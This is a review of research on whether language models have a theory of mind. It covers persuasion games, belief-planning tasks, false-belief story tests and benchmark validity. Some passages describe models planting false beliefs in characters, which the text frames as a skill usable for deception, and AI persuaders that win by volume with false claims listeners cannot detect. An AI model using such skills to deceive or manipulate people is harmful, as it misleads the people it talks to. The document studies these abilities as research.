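The car sellers knew what the buyer wanted but could not plan around it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames to test this ability, called "planning theory of mind", which means working out how to change somebody's beliefs so that the person acts differently.

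A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The target doesn't know four of these nine facts and at first prefers, say, proposal C. It will choose A only if it learns the right two facts and not too many others. If the persuader reveals all four missing facts, the target chooses B instead.

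The target is a scripted program that chooses whatever best fits its values and the facts it has. It answers questions honestly but volunteers nothing. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's newer o3 and then replaced the program with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others acted on their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. Disclosing facts at random succeeds about 7.5% of the time.

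| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Scripted program | o1-preview | Not reliably above chance | 78% |
| Scripted program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

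When the target was scripted and its values were hidden, people asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game against 4.7) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5 against 5.3). When people role-played the target, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but still succeeded half the time. The same messages would have persuaded the scripted target in only 2% of those games.

People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they were more cooperative. They volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two options seemed equally good, they could choose the one the persuader preferred, whereas the program always kept its first choice. In 19% of the role-playing games, the human target ended up with a better option than the program would have chosen, and in none with a worse one.

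The human scores are an uncertain baseline. People did no better with the program when its values were shown on the screen, which is odd if inferring those values was the hard part. Some participants never succeeded in five attempts, so many may not have understood the game. The researchers acknowledge that o3 could have failed because it is weak at multi-step planning, and not because it lacks a causal model of minds. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

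### Producing beliefs through action

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests persuasion without conversation. A model receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Anne wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, the model can let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or several goals at once.

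Six models attempted 600 tasks each, and 40 people completed 15 each. The table covers the 440 tasks that required at least one false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts. In the question version, the model identifies who believes what in a story where the goal has already been met.

| Model | Brings the beliefs about | Answers questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
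| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

People scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lower than GPT-5, the only model that did significantly better than they did. The models' success also varied more than people's when the same tasks took place in a different setting, such as a hotel or a military base.

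GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only predict beliefs, not plan how to produce them. MindGames, however, also requires the persuader to discover what the target values and knows. Slater and colleagues' characters have no preferences, go wherever the model sends them and never suspect anything, so the study shows that a 2025 model could plan which beliefs a passive observer would form. Every model found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones, which the researchers consider a good sign for safety. But a model that can produce a false belief in four cases out of five has a skill that could be used for deception, as the agenda warned.

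### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on whether strong persuasion needs a model of the listener. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, people discussed a political issue or a charity with an AI system or a human persuader. On political issues, elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6% of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised them by 21.3%. Most of the effect on opinion faded, and 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later.

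The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

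Offering many arguments can make up for not knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making more claims may raise the chance of including the one a person is most receptive to. o3 did something similar in MindGames, where it gave people many facts and asked few questions.

The number of claims probably does not fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. They were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made twelve. They may have succeeded partly by choosing claims that suited the listener, but the study did not test this. It also did not compare the AI with a version that knew nothing about the listener's replies, so the AI may have tailored its arguments to some extent too. Strong persuasion is therefore possible with little modelling of the listener,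 and a high persuasion score is weak evidence of understanding.

### Scores on the five tests

The results are better for vertical research than for horizontal research. An assistant inferred strangers' goals and made their work easier. The horizontal results are mixed: inference helped negotiators who spoke honestly, but none of these experiments shows that it raises joint value among parties who gain by misleading each other.

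| Test | Vertical: AssistanceZero | Horizontal: negotiation | Horizontal: persuasion and planned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Indirect evidence: PPO without a separate goal predictor built little | Partial: models infer priorities, and messages improve estimates based on offers | Partial: GPT-5 planned for passive observers, o3 failed with hidden values |
| New partners | Pass: real people and unfamiliar houses | Not shown: in the tests of inference, agents mostly met copies of the same model | Partial: o3 persuaded strangers, but apparently without modelling them closely |
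| Use | Pass: a correction changes what the assistant builds | Partial: agents act on known priorities but trade badly | Partial: GPT-5 passes, and o3 does so only when it can see the target's values |
| Joint gain | Pass for common interests only | Partial: more unanimous deals if messages are honest, little gain in car sales | Not shown: the main scores count only the persuader's success |
| Soundness | Partial: a single building game and no comparison with full training from human feedback | Partial: NegotiationToM cannot detect successful concealment, and the six-party result comes from one scenario | Partial: the scripted target may penalise ordinary conversation, and persuasion has other causes |

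## The dispute over false-belief tests of language models

Slater and colleagues' models had to create false beliefs. Most tests of theory of mind in language models are less demanding, requiring the model only to read a short story and answer a question about what a character believes. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what a correct answer proves. One researcher first rated a model as equal to nine-year-old children and later rated the same model below three-year-olds.

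### The Sally-Anne story

The psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief test in 1983 to study when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test of 1985, which ToMnet's designers adapted. Sally puts a marble in her basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, to check whether the child followed the story. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six.

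A variant from 1987 uses a container with unexpected contents, such as a crayon box full of sweets. The child has to say what someone who has seen only the outside will expect to find inside. Harder versions test the child's understanding of recursive beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look (a second-order belief).

Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass by reporting where the marble is. But a test made up only of false beliefs leaves another shortcut open:

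| Strategy | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Say where the marble is now | Wrong | Right |
| Say where the marble was at first | Right | Wrong |
| Work out what Sally knows | Right | Right |

Only a test with both kinds of story can rule out both shortcuts. Researchers call the stories in which the character is right "true-belief controls", and leaving them out caused many of the later problems.

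### From weak results to the level of a nine-year-old

In September 2022, Trott, Jones and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave such stories to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3. Both named the object's original location more often when the character had not seen the move, but GPT-3's predictions accounted for only part of the effect in people.

A month later, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence. They tested it on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in the style of Sally-Anne. The largest GPT-3 model answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly, such as where the object really was. On 1,342 questions about what characters believed, it scored at most 60%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. On SocialIQa, which tests understanding of people's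 motives and reactions in everyday situations, it scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

Kosinski (February 2023) reported the opposite trend in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, half about moved objects and half about unexpected contents. A model solved a task only if it answered six questions correctly, three about the story and three about a version with the two locations or contents swapped. The original GPT-3 solved about 30% of the tasks. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, and davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, solved 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. He suggested that the ability might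 have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, since nobody seemed to have built it in deliberately.

The two studies agree about the older models but conflict over whether general progress in language models would be enough. Kosinski's results looked like a quick refutation of the view that it would not. However, the character held a false belief in all 40 of his stories, so a model that always chose the outdated location or the misleading label would have got every belief question right.

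### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, exposed this weakness within the same month. He took Kosinski's stories and changed a detail so that the character should no longer hold a false belief.

In the original, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside, and reads the label. The model continues an unfinished sentence about Sam, and the researcher records how probable each next word is. GPT-3.5 was right about both the contents of the bag and Sam's belief. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when the sentence was about what Sam sees on opening the bag, and "chocolate" 99% when it was about what she believes is inside.

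Ullman then changed the story to say that the bag was made of transparent plastic and that its contents were visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 nevertheless gave a 95% probability to her believing that the bag was full of chocolate, and 0% to her believing that it was full of popcorn.

GPT-3.5 answered differently when the question was less direct. Completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it preferred popcorn by 58% to 36%. It thus attributed two incompatible beliefs to her, depending on the wording. Ullman at first reported a failure on this question too, then traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in his text, which should not affect a model with a stable grasp of what Sam knows.

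He made seven other changes, some of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away:

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
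| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark tells John by phone that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that solves a hundred small multiplications, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely at 213 × 261 would score about 99%. Yet the failure suggests that it has memorised answers and has no general method.

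Some of the altered stories are fairer than others. Several of the cat stories keep Kosinski's closing sentence, which states that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. That fits badly with a phone call in which Mark tells him about the move. Ullman tested only the model, so he could not show how many people would get these stories wrong. The popcorn stories are clearer, since a reader is unlikely to think that Sam is misled by a label she wrote.

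### Shallow cues

Three months later, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned these few examples into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. They tested 15 language models on six kinds of task and wrote a new set of 183 questions, which combined Kosinski's stories with true-belief controls and alterations like Ullman's. The models did worse on the altered stories, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that they relied on shallow cues, like the horse in the title, which had seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

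*Brain in a Vat* (2023) presents an example from this research as a failure by ChatGPT. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT could handle the story when Natalie left the room before the move but not when she stayed.

Results also varied widely between tests. One model scored 96% on a set of stories about the social behaviour of triangles and circles, but on faux pas, where somebody says something awkward without knowing it, even the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer. GPT-4 answered 70–73% of a sample of ToMi questions correctly, depending on the format, which was little better than davinci-003's 67–71%. Kosinski would soon report a much larger improvement for GPT-4.

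### Kosinski's stricter test

Kosinski revised his study twice in 2023 on the advice of reviewers. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), published in PNAS in October 2024, added three true-belief controls to each story. In the popcorn-bag controls, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The cousin's message closely resembles one of Ullman's changes. The original story and its three controls each had a reversed version, and the model had to answer one question about the facts and one about the belief for every version. A task counted as solved only if all 16 answers were correct, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening by guessing between two options.

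The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, using the final paper's figures.

| Model | Original stories | Revised stories | With true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95 | not given | 75 |

Ullman had been right about the model he tested. It lost most of its success once the tasks included characters whose beliefs were true, and it ranked below three-year-olds in Kosinski's own comparison. GPT-4 kept most of its score and matched six-year-olds, solving 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the tasks about moved objects.

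These percentages exaggerate the difference between the models. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of individual questions correctly would solve 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%. Real errors cluster, and davinci-003's clustered in the controls, but a modest improvement on individual questions can still greatly increase the percentage of tasks solved. This strict scoring also makes the comparison with children unfair to the models, because studies of children usually score more leniently.

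Some papers do not reflect the correction. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites an intermediate score of 35% for davinci-003, and in June 2026 *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* still reported a score of 93% and performance at the level of a nine-year-old.

### What a failure proves

Kosinski also replied to Ullman, who had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight variations on them. Kosinski argued that a handful of failures cannot show how often a model succeeds. That is true, but Ullman was asking whether the model had a general method, and a whole class of failures is good evidence on that question. Kosinski's own controls then showed that davinci-003's failures were common.

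His other reply, which has held up better, is that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as some children failed an intelligence test because they didn't know the word "regatta". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing the story in small steps. They found that models often did badly because they missed the common-sense inference that somebody who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann add that spelling out such implications removed many of the errors.

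This explains the failures but doesn't fully excuse them, because physics is only part of what the model was missing. It also failed to connect what Sam can see with what Sam knows, which psychologists count as part of theory of mind. Young children make this connection, as Ullman pointed out. An assistant that needs it stated would be of limited use with real people, who rarely explain what they can see.

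In a letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) objected that developers had probably trained or engineered the newer models to solve false-belief tasks, given how suddenly the scores had risen. A model trained to do so should attribute false beliefs even to characters who have none, so they proposed the transparent container as a test, apparently unaware that Ullman had already used it. They also asked for tasks with radically different patterns, because changing only the names and objects in an old plot proves little.

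Kosinski could partly rule out memorisation. The original stories dated from August 2021 and his models' training data from before September 2021, so the models could not have memorised the stories from his publications, though they could still have learned from similar ones. He regarded that as natural, because children also learn about minds partly from stories, and argued that a model that only repeated old solutions would fail the controls. GPT-4 passed most of them. In the popcorn-bag controls, it assigned "popcorn" a probability of 88.5% when Sam had looked inside and 99.6% when her cousin had told her.

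Pang and colleagues offered an alternative explanation but no new measurements. GPT-4's score is therefore still the best early evidence that a language model could follow both true and false beliefs through a story, though every story used one of two basic plots.

### Comparisons with adults

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a range of tests to 1,907 adults, and repeatedly to models from the GPT and LLaMA2 families, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both scored close to the maximum on the false-belief test, so it could no longer distinguish between them.

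On the faux pas test, GPT-4 did poorly and LLaMA2 did better than people. In a typical story, a guest says they like every cake except apple pie, when the hosts have just baked one. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the awkward fact. They found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, probably because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is correct in a faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer. The ranking therefore reflected the models' response habits more than their understanding.

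Keller and Eisenmann also report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen many of these older tests in training. Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of tests in 2024 to avoid this problem, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

Street, Siy and colleagues made the most ambitious claim of that year in the title of their paper, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (cited in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). "Higher-order" refers to recursive beliefs. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Van Duijn and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but did not always pass reworded versions. Adult-level scores on one set of stories may therefore not carry over to another.

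### How long the claims stood

| Claim | Made by | Challenged by | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 lacks theory of mind, and size alone will not help | Sap and colleagues, October 2022 | Kosinski, February 2023 | Four months |
| GPT-3.5 performs like a nine-year-old | Kosinski, February 2023 | Ullman, February 2023 | Less than a month |
| Altered stories show that GPT-3.5 has nothing like theory of mind | Ullman, February 2023 | Kosinski, by February 2024 | A year at most |
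| GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old | Kosinski, in PNAS, October 2024 | Pang and colleagues, July 2025 | Eight months |

Claims in this dispute were challenged quickly, but only the one about nine-year-olds was refuted outright, by figures from its own author. Sap and colleagues' measurements of GPT-3 still stand, though their forecast has held up poorly. The models also changed faster than the arguments about them, and the model Ullman had tested was almost two years old by the time Kosinski's paper appeared in PNAS.

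### A perfect score from GPT-5

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports a nearly perfect result for GPT-5 on a harder story, which psychologists had tried on adults in 2007, in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a January workshop. In the story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container, next to purple, red and green ones, and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the containers. The model has to state how likely Alice is to look first in each container.

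Adults find this surprisingly hard because of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what they know influence their judgement of what others believe. People who knew where the violin was rated Alice 11 percentage points more likely to look there, and another 15 points more likely if that container now stood where the blue one had been. They gave the correct answer, the blue container, a probability of only 59–71%.

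GPT-5 gave it about 100% in every condition and at every reasoning-effort setting. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the story did not reveal the violin's new location and about 77% when it did. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gave it 12–35% and seemed to be estimating where the violin could be, regardless of what Alice believed.

The human figures support an old objection to Ullman's argument, that people also make mistakes when a familiar story changes. His critics could fairly ask why a machine should have to be more consistent than a person. But the mistakes differ in kind, because the adults still gave most of the probability to the right container, whereas GPT-3.5 was almost certain that Sam believed there was chocolate when she could see there was none. In any case, Ullman required that a pass generalise, and human mistakes do not show that a model's passes do.

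GPT-5's score doesn't settle that question either. The experiment has no true-belief control. Alice's belief is false in every condition, so a program that always names the first container would also score 100%. The experiment does rule out the curse of knowledge and confusion about the rearranged containers. GPT-5 may also know the research. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, 46–62% of its reasoning records mentioned published findings. It still overestimated how well people would do, predicting that they would give the blue container 80–85%. A system that works with people has to anticipate their mistakes as well as the correct answer, and GPT-5 only partly did so here. It also did worse on Slater and colleagues' stories, where it answered 77% of the belief questions correctly.

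### Right answers, wrong beliefs

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models that answer correctly have also kept track of the other beliefs in a story. It uses 895 short stories from Chen and colleagues' 2024 collection. A model first lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate step, it is given 22,343 beliefs and classifies each one, for instance as private, shared or public knowledge.

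The score for the lists, F₁, combines precision, the share of the model's listed beliefs that match the reference list, with recall, the share of the reference list that the model found:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 12 of a model's 20 beliefs match and it has found half of the reference list, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F₁ is 0.55, or 55%.

| Model | Answers questions about the story (%) | Lists the beliefs (F₁, %) | Classifies who has access to the information (%) |
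|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 61.6 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Mistral Large | 73.5 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3 | 47.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0 | 58.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5 | not given | not tested | 66.9 |

Bawatneh and colleagues found that Gemma 3 ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but attributed knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent. Models listed plain facts more reliably than beliefs, and had the most trouble working out who knew what.

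The F₁ scores understate how well the models did. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 72.9% when the researchers compared its lists with human ones for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched, and replacing it with a more lenient judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The models' ranking changed little, so it is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

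### Against human players

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (August 2026) used games instead of stories in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the study, 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models played games in which anticipating the opponent helps a player do better. This moves from literal towards functional theory of mind, because the player has to act on a prediction.

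In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participants played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that took account of how they would react to its choices. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points on average, which was not significantly different from people. The other models earned significantly less than people when they received only the rules and the history of the game. All three improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing:

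| Model | Points without a prediction | Points with a prediction | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

However, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than a coin toss, so better forecasts cannot explain why the other two models improved. Players who changed their move more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

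GPT-5 succeeded most clearly at rock, paper, scissors, where it faced opponents with three different depths of reasoning. It adjusted its own depth to each and did better than people. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, which makes it harder to rely on familiar patterns in text.

Sohail and colleagues collected the models' answers between August and October 2025. The newest models in Yongsatianchot's and Bawatneh and colleagues' tests are also GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so these scores come from models about a generation older than the much stronger ones of late 2026. They are weak evidence about whether current models still fail altered stories.

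### Scores on the five tests

| Test | False-belief tests of language models |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Pass on short stories: GPT-4 solved 75% of tasks with controls that defeat any fixed answer |
| New partners | Partial: new characters and stories, but GPT-3.5 failed small alterations and GPT-5's perfect score comes from a single plot |
| Use | Not tested by the stories, where an answer has no consequences; GPT-5 adapted to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games |
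| Joint gain | Not tested: the stories involve no partner, and the games reward outplaying an opponent |
| Soundness | Weak for the early scores, which fell sharply once controls were added; partial for the later ones, which still depend on familiar plots or on other models as judges |

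## What theory-of-mind benchmarks measure

A high test score is evidence of understanding only if nothing simpler could have produced it. The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman led researchers to rule out one simple explanation, that the model always names the object's old location. A model might still score well by picking up patterns in the wording of the questions. It might also fail for reasons unrelated to minds, such as losing track of who is in which room.

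### Two meanings of "having" a theory of mind

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether these models have a theory of mind partly because they define the ability differently. For some, a model has it if it gives the answers that people give. Others require the model to reach those answers by the same kind of computation as people. The strictest definition also specifies that computation as representing how mental states cause actions and reasoning backwards from an action to the mental state behind it.

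Hu, Sosa and Ullman use multiplication as a comparison, as Ullman did in his earlier paper. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up stored products. If its owner adds every problem it gets wrong to the table, its score rises but its method stays the same. They call the equivalent in language models "training away", which means training a model on the failures that critics have found. Because outsiders cannot check for this in closed models, Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend testing models with public, fixed parameters.

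On this view, both sides of the false-belief dispute could be right. The favourable studies mostly showed that models match human answers, while the critics used altered stories to test whether the models' method was human-like too. Ullman, one of those critics, concedes with his co-authors that altered stories can also mislead. People do worse on them too, though not as badly as the models. Written stories also give hints that a puppet show would not. If a story mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

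The 2020 agenda is closer to the lenient definition, since any adequate prediction counts, regardless of method. Even a lookup table would qualify for the situations it covers. But an agent that cooperates with strangers will meet situations that nobody stored in advance, and its method determines whether its success on the test extends to them.

Some of the problems are older than language models. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review of 220 measures for young children. The review found that 75.5% of the measures covered only beliefs, and that only 20.2% had any information about their reliability or validity, such as whether a child who takes the test twice gets a similar result. The Cooperative AI agenda treats preferences as a separate part of understanding, so a test of beliefs alone covers only some of its goals for understanding.

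### Patterns that only a machine would notice

People who check a benchmark can spot a confusing question, but they may not notice that the correct option tends to share more words with the question than the wrong one does. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models. Almost all checked for problems that people can see, but fewer than half looked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. None of the studies that looked for such patterns found a model better than people. All five that reported or implied better-than-human results skipped this check, though Soubki and Rambow had to guess human performance for one of them.

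They then took four of the datasets and trained three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, on part of each. The models have 110 to 248 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and few researchers would credit them with a theory of mind.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the small models after training | Larger models above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 97–100% | Yes, by the surveyors' estimate |
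| BigToM | 93–97% | Yes |
| FANToM | 49–66% | No |
| Common-ToM | 61% | No |

This is stronger evidence about the datasets than about the large models. The small models were trained on similar questions from the same source, so they could learn regularities that a large model without that training may never use. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that SimpleToM and BigToM might also be easier, but a model still does not need much ability to score almost perfectly on either.

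The result casts some doubt on Hu, Sosa and Ullman's recommendation of BigToM and AGENT as examples of tests built around the underlying computation. BigToM did badly in this check, and ToMnet-G had learned shortcuts in AGENT, though AGENT's own tests with omitted trials revealed them.

### A program that keeps track of the story

A low score can also be misleading. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why a model might wrongly answer a question about a character. It may misread an event, lose track of the situation as events accumulate, or get the facts right but draw the wrong conclusion about what the character believes or wants.

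To separate these, they gave part of the work to an ordinary program. A language model first translates the story into a formal planning language, listing the people, places, objects and utterances at the start, then the events in order. The planning language has only seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. Each has preconditions and effects. For example, a person must be near a microwave to open it, and opening it lets them see what is inside. The program goes through the events in order, skips any whose preconditions do not hold, and records the state after each one. The language model then receives this record and answers the question.

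GPT-4o was run on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about a person's actions in a household, and on MuMA-ToM, which has 900 examples of several people acting and talking.

| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMa-ToM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| Events translated into formal actions | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Formal actions and the program's record of the state | 88.3 | 88.8 |
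| People | 82.5 | 93.5 |

On FANToM, a set of conversations in which some participants miss part of the discussion, the full method raised GPT-4o's score from 45.3% to 78.5%. The translation alone produced 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 gained on MuMa-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on complex benchmarks mainly because of unreliable parsing and state tracking, rather than limits in reasoning about beliefs.

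Their error analysis at first seems to contradict this. They inspected 40 of the questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full method. The program's record was faulty in 13 cases. In the other 27 it was correct, but GPT-4o reasoned badly about beliefs or hypothetical situations. In one of these, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips, although a person who passes over something in plain view probably doesn't want it.

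The two findings are compatible because the 40 cases come from the roughly 12% of questions that were still answered wrong. If two thirds of those are reasoning errors, they make up about 8% of all questions. Without help, GPT-4o got 39% wrong on MMToM-QA and 58% on MuMa-ToM, so the remaining reasoning errors equal about a fifth of its original errors on the first benchmark and a seventh on the second. Because the sample is small, reasoning errors could plausibly make up anywhere from half to four fifths of the remaining errors, but even four fifths would be a minority of the original errors.

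A more serious objection is that the program does part of the task being tested, because it records who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. In the Sally-Anne story, noticing that Sally did not see the marble move is most of the task, yet Yi and colleagues count it as state tracking. They have shown that GPT-4o answers well when a program keeps track of who saw what, but not that the model's reasoning about beliefs was sound all along.

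The results by question type also complicate the diagnosis. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o answered 85.3% of the belief questions correctly without help and 91.0% with the full method, while its score on goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.3% on beliefs without the method and 92.7% with it, but its score on goals rose from 51.5% to 89.0%. On this benchmark, then, the program mostly helped the models infer people's goals. This is plausible, because inferring a goal often depends on which objects the person saw and left behind, and the program lists them. On MuMa-ToM, GPT-4o improved on belief questions too, from 57.8% to 88.7%.

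The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex theory of mind tests, Meta shows* had earlier reported on ExploreToM, a system for generating difficult stories. Models struggled even more with basic state tracking, which means following what happens in the story, than with theory of mind. But the researchers also found that models improved at theory of mind only when their training data focused explicitly on it, which suggests that state tracking is only part of the difficulty.

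The distinction may not matter much to a user. An assistant that forgets who was in the meeting will misjudge what a colleague knows, whatever the cause. A low score on these benchmarks is still a useful sign that a model may fail at the whole task, but it doesn't show which ability is missing.

### What language statistics can account for

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of people's performance a system could acquire just by learning which words tend to follow which. They gave 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) the false-belief passages that Trott and others wrote for their 2022 study of GPT-3.

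In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log odds = ln(P(garage) / P(fridge))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10%, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive when David was away and negative when he watched the move. The researchers used 16 versions of each of 12 such scenarios, varying whether the character saw the move, which location came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence used "thinks" or "looks for". Every passage mentioned each location twice, so counting mentions would not help the model.

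Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on what the character knew. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with an average of 82.7% for the 613 human participants and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

The models in the main sample are small by current standards, with at most about 32 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues also tried seven larger ones, most with around 70 billion. All seven responded to what the character knew, but the best scored 73.4%, slightly below the best of the smaller models. They did not test the closed frontier models, so the results cannot show that language models in general perform worse than people.

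The results are more informative about the role of language statistics. For every model, whether the character had seen the move helped to predict people's answers even after the researchers accounted for the model's word probabilities. People were therefore using something that these probabilities did not capture.

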